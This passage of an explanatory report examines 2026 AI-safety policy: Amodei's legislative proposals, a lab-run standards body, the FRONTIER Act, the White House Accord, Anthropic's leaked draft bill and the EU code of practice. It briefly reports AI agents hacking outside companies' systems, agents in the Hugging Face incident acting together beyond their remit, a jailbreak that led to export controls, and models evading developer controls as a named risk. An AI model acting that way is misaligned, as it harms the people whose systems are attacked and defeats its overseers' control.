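Outside evaluators make the other steps more realistic, because rivals won't slow down together unless each can check that the others have done so. Amodei also explained why he had not supported the calls for a pause in 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so the extra time would have been wasted. In 2026 he expected an extra year or two to be very useful for safety research.

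On November 30, Amodei turned this into a five-part outline for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside labs, speed limits on AI self-improvement, and a broader power to control the pace of AI. A speed limit could require a lab to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause because he thought it was infeasible and did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

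The speed limit is the part most influenced by safety research, which has long treated runaway self-improvement as a central danger. The limit would hold back the labs best at automating their research, probably including Anthropic. But if every lab has to wait equally long, rivals will find it harder to overtake the leader.

Some critics accepted the danger but did not want Amodei to decide what to do about it. Karpf agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. These critics' objection applies more to private agreements between labs than to Amodei's November outline, since Congress would have to write and pass the law. Terry (2026), in *Dario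 Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that even the outline got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### A joint standards body without a supervisor

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also began to set up their own standards body. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traces the idea to July 14, when DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on one.

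The companies had first wanted the government to take part. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises reporting by The Information. The draft stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

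So the labs began planning a body of their own. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, and provisionally called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn the labs' voluntary promises into more specific standards, and decide who was qualified to audit the companies. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some of them doubted that CAISI had the resources to do enough.

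The list of possible scientific advisers included two prominent safety researchers: Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, an originator of safety frameworks. Christiano would not be a complete outsider, since he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. If the two took the job, safety researchers would have a direct say in the standards. But the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list, and they had reportedly sounded out Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, to run the organisation.

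No federal agency could overrule SAFA, which makes it weaker than the FARO that Google proposed in June. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The labs can reply that a private standard is better than none while Washington refuses to act, and legislators could later adopt it. At first, SAFA would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models. According to 李, some people in the industry also worried that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially those that publish their models openly.

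### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the main bipartisan House bill on frontier AI, on July 23. It turned the frontier provisions of their 269-page June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, into a stand-alone bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

The bill places more duties on larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists requirements for documents describing each model, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois's law has much the same requirements. The bill's preemption clause might rule out stronger state measures, such as the independent risk reviews in the Massachusetts proposal.

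It isn't clear who advised on the bill. The sponsors released the June draft to collect comments from industry, researchers and the public, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports, but they do not appear to have published a list of advisers. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and led the House's bipartisan AI task force in 2024, so he may have needed less guidance than most legislators. The bill contains ideas from safety research that could have come from researchers, the labs or the state laws. Comparing the June comments with the July text would help show which.

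The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had passed committee had reached the House floor by September 17. There is no sign of a floor vote on the act since then. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, although its sponsors can introduce it again. Trahan may want a different version, since she called for a federal minimum standard in November.

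### Lunch at the White House

On September 29 Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met the leaders of the AI industry over lunch. Axios had obtained a list of 31 confirmed guests that morning, which Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, published. It included:

- the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with Elon Musk
- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its chief executive was at a company event in San Francisco
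- investors and the heads of chip, software and security companies
- Vice President JD Vance, several cabinet members and other senior officials
- David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, who still advised him

None of the people named was an independent safety researcher or came from a university, an outside evaluator or an advocacy group. Amodei did early research on AI safety, but he was there as the head of a company. The list was incomplete, since the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, also attended the signing, but no report of the event mentions a safety researcher.

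Musk and Huang sat on either side of Trump, while Amodei was near the far end of the table (汤, 2026, *白宫AI闭门会，史上最贵一桌饭，马斯克、黄仁勋左右护法*). Seating is weak evidence of influence, but the origin of the day's agreement also suggests that Amodei had less influence than some other executives. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the agreement to a conversation involving Zuckerberg. A source told Gold that he had started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

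OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legal obligations, and Trump described it as "morally binding". The accord leaves room for later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

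The Accord includes some ideas from safety research, and Amodei later cited the Accord as support for putting evaluators inside labs. But outside evaluation was already in Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and several of the labs' proposals, so its inclusion in the Accord does not show that Amodei or any researcher persuaded the president. Some signatories broke the similar Seoul pledge of 2024, so its inclusion also does not guarantee that anyone will carry out the evaluations.

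The government's next moves were contradictory. That evening Trump signed an order replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The next morning Ferguson revealed that the FTC had been investigating the industry for weeks, including several companies that had just signed. Days later Trump appointed Ferguson to a new Super Intelligence Force, which was to manage the government's relations with the same companies.

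The Accord also lets the companies meet regularly to set safety standards, which the labs had said was difficult under competition law. Austin interprets this as an informal waiver that the administration could withdraw if the labs used their meetings to slow development. On that reading, the three labs could build SAFA only as long as Trump liked what they did with it.

### What the administration objected to

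Trump objected mainly that regulation would hold America back. In his view, AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and the industry's leaders "have to self-police" it (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026). He took advice from Huang and Sacks and wanted American companies to outpace China (The New Indian Express, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, 2026). Earlier in the autumn he had threatened labs with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down.

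Amodei had tried to answer the point about China. He supported strict export controls on chips and thought a coordinated slowdown could preserve America's lead. He also welcomed the administration's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But nobody has yet shown how governments would verify an international slowdown, and without verification Trump has some reason to fear that China would gain from one.

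Sacks made a more specific complaint in October about a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The draft set its threshold at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more companies. Sacks expected it to reach most of Silicon Valley eventually and damage startups. Legislators could update the threshold or exempt companies below a certain revenue, as California partly does.

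When Amodei published his November outline, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some force, because Anthropic was already doing several of the things it wanted the law to require, and new rules usually cost small companies proportionally more than large ones. But proposing rules does not prove capture. Congress had not adopted the plan, and some parts, especially the blocking power and the speed limit, could be very expensive for Anthropic.

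Companies can also bend policy towards their interests by preventing regulation. The White House shelved its draft order after objections from Huang, who sells chips to the labs, and Zuckerberg, who runs a competitor. Sacks is himself a technology investor. The administration may have agreed with them for its own reasons, but the same test should apply to their advice as to Amodei's.

### What moved politicians?

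The labs had warned about catastrophic risks for years without getting much from Washington. Amodei admits it was hard to convince most policymakers while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology. He believes that changed when Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack. The timing supports him, since Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in June and Obernolte and Trahan released their draft the same month. Google describes the order as outlining early government access to models with new abilities in sensitive national security areas. Politicians seem to have responded more to a demonstrated ability than to a forecast, although they may have begun work on the order and the draft before Mythos appeared.

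The Hugging Face incident cannot explain those first steps, because OpenAI didn't disclose it until July 21. The FRONTIER Act followed two days later, but its main ideas were already in the June draft. The incident did more to make a slowdown a serious political question, and Basu describes the September Accord as Washington's response to the industry's recent safety failures. So incidents probably persuaded the White House to act, but not to accept binding rules.

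The public wanted more than the Accord offered. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% supported a pause to put safeguards in place. In another poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. But Californians had also favoured SB 1047 by a wide margin in 2024, so public support doesn't easily explain why Washington acted in 2026. Public support may have mattered more once an election was close. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats seemed to be taking voters' unhappiness about AI seriously after the November midterms.

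The effect of the labs' own warnings is harder to isolate. Amodei's September essay and the favourable replies from other chief executives helped put a slowdown on the agenda, and he was at the White House within about two weeks. But Trump rejected his main request. The companies also disagreed among themselves, so Trump, who wanted light regulation, could take the advice of those that wanted it too.

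Safety research influenced policy mostly through these other causes. METR's independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a clear example. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used its findings in his political argument when he described how the agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Researchers had much less success before anything went wrong. On the day of the lunch, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outsiders.

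Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined the calls for AI legislation. They will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

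## What did Anthropic's leaked draft bill show?

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026 covered dangers that safety researchers have long worried about, but would have made it hard for the government to act on them. On several points it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, and than the framework Anthropic had published in June. After safety advocates attacked the draft, the company changed its position on state laws but still held that a court should decide whether to block a model.

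### How the draft reached Congress

Anthropic drafted the bill after some congressional offices asked to see its June proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, in the form of a bill. In a December 7 post, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translates in full, Amodei said he told his staff to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious about the framework and wasn't just using it to look good. He also thought that federal AI legislation might, for the first time, do more than override state laws.

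Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company shared the text with a small number of offices already working on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his explanation at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and says the company was offering the draft as late as September.

Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, citing three unnamed people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico did not say which lawmakers Anthropic had approached or whether any planned to introduce the bill. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the draft was real and said it represented the June framework. "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," the spokesperson added.

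The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act set up a public inbox for comments on their June draft, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. Anthropic's draft had no such public review, but safety advocates identified its main weaknesses within days of Politico publishing it. Without the leak, the congressional offices would have had to find those weaknesses themselves.

### How the government could have stopped a model

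Much of the draft resembled existing state laws. Frontier labs would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. The main addition was a procedure for stopping a dangerous model:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a lab and its models. The lab may pay them as long as the payment does not depend on the results.
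2. If evaluators find an "imminent enumerated risk", they must tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.
3. If the department wants to stop the model, it asks the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for an order. It must make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluators have said.
4. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge must also consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

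The government could use this procedure only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

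Cimino defended the threshold by pointing out that it came from California law. The numbers do match those in SB 53, but California uses them to help define the catastrophic risks that a developer must describe and manage, and the state cannot block a model. Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may step in. The draft also requires an imminent risk, while SB 53 refers to a "material" one. A high threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a lab can always disclose more than it has to. In a law about stopping models, a high threshold forces officials to wait until they can show that a disaster is close.

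The incidents of summer 2026 show how difficult that could be. AI agents had hacked or probed several companies' systems, but none of the reported incidents appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. If an evaluator found similar behaviour in a new model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that something much worse was imminent. TechCrunch, which Bot Mutiny quotes, thought the draft's risks were rather far from the incidents that had alarmed the industry. The draft did cover hacking and loss of control, so the problem was mainly the amount of harm it required.

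### How it compares with the FRONTIER Act

Comparing the leaked draft with the FRONTIER Act holds the draft to a high standard. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* judged the June version of the Act the best-drafted federal AI bill to date, after a section-by-section review done with help from Anthropic's own model Fable. The table below relies mainly on Hashim, who compared the two bills three days after the leak.

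| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Required, but evaluators certify themselves | Required, with standards or licensing for evaluators |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court | The government can stop the release of risky models |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Overrides laws on much the same subjects |
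| State orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Not allowed | No equivalent ban |
| Child safety laws | States keep them | States keep them |
| Labs' security | Good provisions | Weaker |
| Models escaping containment | Has ways of handling it | Weaker |
| Risks from automated AI research | Has ways of handling them | Weaker |

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so some of the criticism of Anthropic's preemption clause applies equally to the Act. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

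Hashim considered the sections on security, containment and automated research meaningful improvements, but thought they did not make up for the weak evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a model. These sections are useful whatever the merits of the rest of the draft, because Congress could add them to the FRONTIER Act without adopting Anthropic's court procedure.

The draft also fell short of Anthropic's June framework. The framework called for evaluators to be rated and assigned to labs, but the draft let evaluators certify themselves, and Mowshowitz understood that each lab would pick its own. The draft also left automated AI research out of the grounds for blocking a model, though it addressed the subject elsewhere. The spokesperson's statement that the bill represented the framework was therefore only partly accurate.

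### What safety advocates objected to

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Developers hire their own auditors in Illinois too, but the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would have to judge catastrophic risk as well as compliance with a lab's own framework. Mowshowitz thinks they would probably be the government's only source of information inside the lab, so if an evaluator was lenient with a client, the Commerce Department might never learn that it had a reason to go to court.

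Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but did not mention the harm of leaving it available. A judge would still hear about that danger, since the department's petition would be based on it. But the omission would give a lab's lawyers a useful argument against an order. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

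Hashim added that the draft was too rigid. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer set their own, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to fully improve itself as early as 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Anthropic had made a similar point when it endorsed SB 53, asking that regulators be able to update the bill's requirements.

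The critics also objected to the timing. Obernolte and Trahan had written their bill before the summer's incidents made AI safety a major political issue. Hashim argued that by October advocates could ask for much more, and that a weak bill from the lab best known for caution could prevent stronger laws later. Mowshowitz worried that lawmakers would use the draft as a template or starting point for negotiation. A lawmaker who wanted light rules could reasonably ask why Congress should demand more than Anthropic did.

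*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as unexpectedly on the defensive. Some critics thought the draft too weak, but David Sacks attacked it for covering too many companies.

### The fear of a government that abuses its powers

The government had recently shut down two of Anthropic's models. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just released, after the Trump administration placed export controls on them. Masnick (2026) reports that a jailbreak prompted the controls and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. According to Politico, officials made the decision during a "whirlwind series of phone calls" with the company's executives.

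Amodei believes that parts of the government are hostile to Anthropic partly because it has campaigned for regulation. If he is right, an official with wide discretion to block models could use it to punish a company for its politics. This risk is a serious reason to involve a court, and the critics largely accept that. Hashim saw the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch, and Mowshowitz also takes the danger of abuse seriously.

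Cimino and Mowshowitz disagree about whether the court should act before or after the government blocks a model. Cimino compared Anthropic's procedure to the way courts handle urgent risks in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. He wants the government to be able to block a model first, with the company then able to challenge the decision quickly. This would make the company bear the cost of the delay, but requiring a judge to rule first would leave the public at risk during the hearing. Because some AI disasters may be irreversible, Mowshowitz's approach seems better. A formal power with a quick appeal would also have been fairer to Anthropic than the phone calls in June.

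It isn't clear that the draft would have protected Anthropic. Cimino said it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, the administration could still have repeated what it did in June, and the draft would have limited the government less than its critics feared. But the draft also barred other federal officials from suspending a model, and a court might have decided that this ruled out some existing powers, including the one used in June.

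Amodei argues that court review makes agencies more careful. That is a good reason to require officials to explain themselves, but it is not a reason for the judge to give no special weight to the evaluators' findings, or for the law to list only the costs of an order.

The government would probably rarely win, because the Commerce Department would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and its evidence might be as ambiguous as Anthropic's own biological tests. Cimino agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power when it is needed, and said Anthropic was open to discussing it.

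### Was preemption the price of a federal law?

Cimino defended preemption partly as a political necessity, saying that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that does not limit state or federal regulation. The history of the FRONTIER Act supports him. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill with preemption before he persuaded Trahan. Cimino also noted that federal law overrides some state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. Anthropic's draft preserved state laws on child protection and whistleblowers, as well as state common law on liability, and it resolved ambiguities in the states' favour.

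But Cimino also said that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz thought the draft fell far short of that. That seems right, because the draft let evaluators certify themselves and its shutdown power would be hard to use.

The preemption clause also conflicted with what Anthropic was asking states to do. The company backed the independent risk reviews proposed in Massachusetts, but its federal draft would probably have blocked them because it overrode state laws on third-party evaluation. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations had told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing stronger safety laws.

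### Amodei had not read the draft

In his December post, Amodei admitted that the company was wrong to package its proposed language as something that looked like a complete bill, and that the language on preemption was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he said the team had exceeded its task. In the full statement, however, he says he told the team to proceed and takes responsibility for the errors.

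Amodei said he had not read the draft because it was not a major effort to pass a bill. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks discussing it with members of Congress and probably presented it in public. He described it as one contribution to a long process in which many legislators would write different parts, and said it was not even a first draft of what Anthropic wanted for 2027.

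This is plausible, since nobody has described him working on the draft as intensively as he says he worked on SB 1047. But it is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on these policies. Amodei gave his description seven weeks later, after the criticism, when the company had good reason to play down the draft's importance.

The draft could also have mattered more to Congress than to Anthropic. The offices had asked for legislative language and could have copied it into a bill whether or not Amodei had read it. A busy congressional office may have little reason to rewrite technical clauses from an expert source, so a company can influence a law even through a document it considers a rough sketch.

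Amodei also maintained that Anthropic's lobbying had always matched its published proposals. His admission about preemption contradicts this, and the draft also treats evaluators differently from the proposals. These differences may have been drafting errors, as he suggests, but they also favoured Anthropic's commercial interests, so critics were reluctant to accept that explanation.

### Did safety researchers help to write it?

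Anthropic has not said who wrote the draft. Amodei attributes related work to the policy team, and neither he nor Cimino mentions a safety researcher when explaining how the draft came about. Researchers may have advised on it, but there is no public evidence that they did, or that anyone asked them to check the final text.

The researchers' ideas are easier to find. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are standard subjects of lab safety research, and Hashim's favourite parts of the draft dealt with security, containment and automated AI research. The most criticised clauses covered the burden of proof, the choice of evaluators and the powers of the states. This split would make sense if policy staff took the list of dangers from researchers and then decided for themselves who could act on them. But it's weak evidence of that, because the policy staff could also have taken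 all of the technical content from Anthropic's published documents.

Researchers could also have given useful advice on the legal clauses. Someone who has tested models for dangerous abilities knows how often the results are inconclusive, and could have warned that "imminent" would be very hard to prove. Earlier drafts with comments from Anthropic's staff would show whether anyone did.

### What changed after the backlash

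Anthropic changed its position most on state laws. Within days of the leak, Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company told lawmakers it would rewrite it. Cimino wanted to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. By December 7, Amodei was saying that federal rules should mainly be a floor, not a ceiling.

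That was a real change from June, when Anthropic had been willing to let federal law override state laws if the federal law was at least as strict. The advocates were probably a large part of the reason, since Cimino promised the revision in response to their criticisms. The November elections may also have helped, because Anthropic could more easily ask for a floor once Democrats had won control of Congress and Trahan had called for a federal minimum standard.

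The backlash had less influence on the company's other new requests. Stanton reports that Amodei's November 30 essay warned against trusting big tech to regulate itself and set out five principles for legislation. But in September, a month before the leak, Amodei had already proposed giving evaluators employee-like access and slowing the pace of development. Cimino said that some of the September ideas were too new for the draft, and Amodei says the policy team was separately turning them into legislative proposals. The criticism may have sped up work that had already begun.

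Anthropic mostly changed how it explained its position on blocking models. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. But he and Amodei both continued to defend a role for the courts, and neither promised to remove the instruction to decide "without deference".

The promised rewrite may never appear. In December Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft more legislative language, and thought an informal framework might be a better way to work with Congress. Members could then write their own bills, which would give the company less control over the wording. A framework would also give outsiders less text to check, which matters because most of the problems in the October draft were in the details. Amodei says Anthropic will support bills or propose changes to them according to how well they fit his November principles. If the new Congress considers a bill that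 lets states set stricter rules and lets officials block a model before going to court, the changes Anthropic proposes will show how far its position has moved.

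## How much say have safety researchers had in Europe and Britain?

In Europe, independent experts, several of them safety researchers, wrote the detailed rules for the most capable AI models. The experts kept a requirement for outside evaluation despite heavy lobbying, whereas legislators in California and New York dropped their audit requirements. But the EU office that enforces the rules has only about 40 people working on AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute has a large staff of experts who test frontier models, but no law requires labs to cooperate with them.

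### Lobbying over the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act ranked AI systems by how risky their intended use was, so it had no obvious place for a model that people could use for almost anything. The large tech companies wanted the legal duties to fall on the businesses that build such models into products. Safety advocates such as the Future of Life Institute wanted the models' developers to have duties too.

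Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, has studied this lobbying in most detail. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) draws on lobbying documents, data from the European Parliament and interviews with about a dozen insiders and experts. It found that American tech companies had tried to keep general-purpose AI out of the law. *Byte by byte* (2023) follows the final negotiations, when France, Germany and Italy supported weaker rules that would let developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

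Negotiators settled the matter in December 2023 after a 36-hour session. Under the Act, developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The law presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice would supply the details.

The Observatory says this compromise severely weakened the binding duties. Developers did get much of what they wanted compared with the stricter rules Parliament had proposed, but they had first tried to escape the law altogether and failed. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably hurt their case more than any research paper did, because it made general-purpose AI hard for legislators to ignore.

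### Who wrote the code

The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the code. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it chose them for their expertise and independence, and they could have no financial interests in the outcome. One working group dealt with transparency and copyright. Three others dealt with systemic risk, and *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, names their nine chairs and vice-chairs:

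- Identifying and assessing risks: Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl
- Technical ways of reducing risks: Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar
- Governance: Marietje Schaake, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel

Anderljung was a lead author of the 2023 paper that proposed testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. Rajkumar co-founded Britain's AI institute, and Zacherl was one of its early members. So some of the people who had developed the ideas were now writing them into official rules directly, rather than through a lab's policy staff.

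The chairs still had to listen to many people. The European Commission counts more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Developers also had their own workshops, where they could talk directly with the chairs. The Commission justified these by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), written with the German group LobbyControl, argues that the workshops gave industry a structural advantage. American companies made up nearly half of those invited. Other participants joined crowded online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office usually considered the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still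 possible.

Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but a private conversation with the people writing the text gives more influence than one vote among hundreds.

The two campaign groups also found that the consultants supporting the AI Office had business ties to Microsoft, Google and other developers. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised submissions. That could have given them some influence over what the chairs read, but there is no public evidence that they used it to help their clients.

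### How the safety chapter changed

The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks. Later drafts changed both the list and what companies had to do about the risks.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | Two tiers, with large-scale discrimination in the mandatory one | Two tiers, with discrimination in the optional one | No tiers |
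| Outside evaluation | Evaluators could request time, computing power and "non-restrictive" access | Required before and after release, with exceptions | Required, except for models "similarly safe" to ones that already comply |
| Adequacy assessments | Reports every six months | A report four weeks after the developer first notifies the AI Office of a model | Removed |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Included | Removed |

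Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared the four versions in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. They concluded that the drafters had made significant concessions, particularly in the final few months, but that the result was still an acceptable compromise.

Lobbying papers help explain some of the changes. Germany has a public register where lobbyists must file the papers they send to its government. Google's entry, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), lists six papers sent to ministries and members of parliament in five months, one of them 102 pages long. Microsoft's entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), shows that the company wrote repeatedly to the economics ministry. The companies had good reason to lobby national governments as well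 as the chairs, because the member states' representatives on the AI Board had to approve the code.

Microsoft got some of what it asked for. In February 2025, its *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objected to the six-monthly reports because they would take safety engineers away from more useful work. In April, its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* asked the drafters to remove the new adequacy assessments, and the final code does not include them. The assessments would have required developers to describe a model's expected abilities and risks before they had finished training it, which Microsoft thought would give an incomplete and misleading picture.

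Microsoft also lost some important arguments. It wanted outside evaluation to be optional because there were few qualified evaluators and no settled standards for their work. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called the outside evaluation requirement probably the most contentious measure in the code. They argued that developers who test their own models are grading their own exams, and that EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers. They wanted developers exempted only if they could not find a qualified evaluator within four weeks. The final code is less strict but still requires outside evaluation of many new models. Microsoft also asked the drafters to take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list, but they kept it on.

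This is good evidence that the drafters did not simply give way to the companies. It also suggests that the drafters' independence mattered, because the companies kept up their pressure until the end. The US government added to it with a letter in April 2025 calling the code excessively burdensome. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, complained that a few leading American companies had privileged access in the final stage. Oueslati had campaigned for outside evaluation and was hardly neutral, but experts in the working groups also told Torchio and Goodger that the process had become much less transparent.

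It is unclear who wanted the whistleblower protections removed. The two Microsoft papers don't mention them.

### The dispute over discrimination

Corporate Europe Observatory's best evidence of industry influence is that Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk, and the drafters did so in the third draft. Google had also filed a confidential *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* on behalf of several developers, so the companies were clearly coordinating their requests.

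The change angered civil society groups and the MEPs who had negotiated the Act. Seven of them protested that protecting fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The digital rights group CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act itself refers to international approaches that treat harmful bias and discrimination as risks.

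The drafters had already created the optional tier in December, before Google and Microsoft asked them to move discrimination into it. The Act also defines systemic risk as risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, which arguably excludes discrimination because much weaker AI systems can discriminate too. Experts who mainly study catastrophic risks may have found that argument persuasive. If so, they would probably have weakened the protections against discrimination even without the lobbying.

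The final code abolished the tiers, but it singles out four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must now also consider whether other risks, such as those to mental health, are systemic. The first three of the four are standard subjects of lab safety research, so safety researchers gained more from the drafting than the groups that work on discrimination, even though both had asked for strict rules.

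### Signing and enforcement

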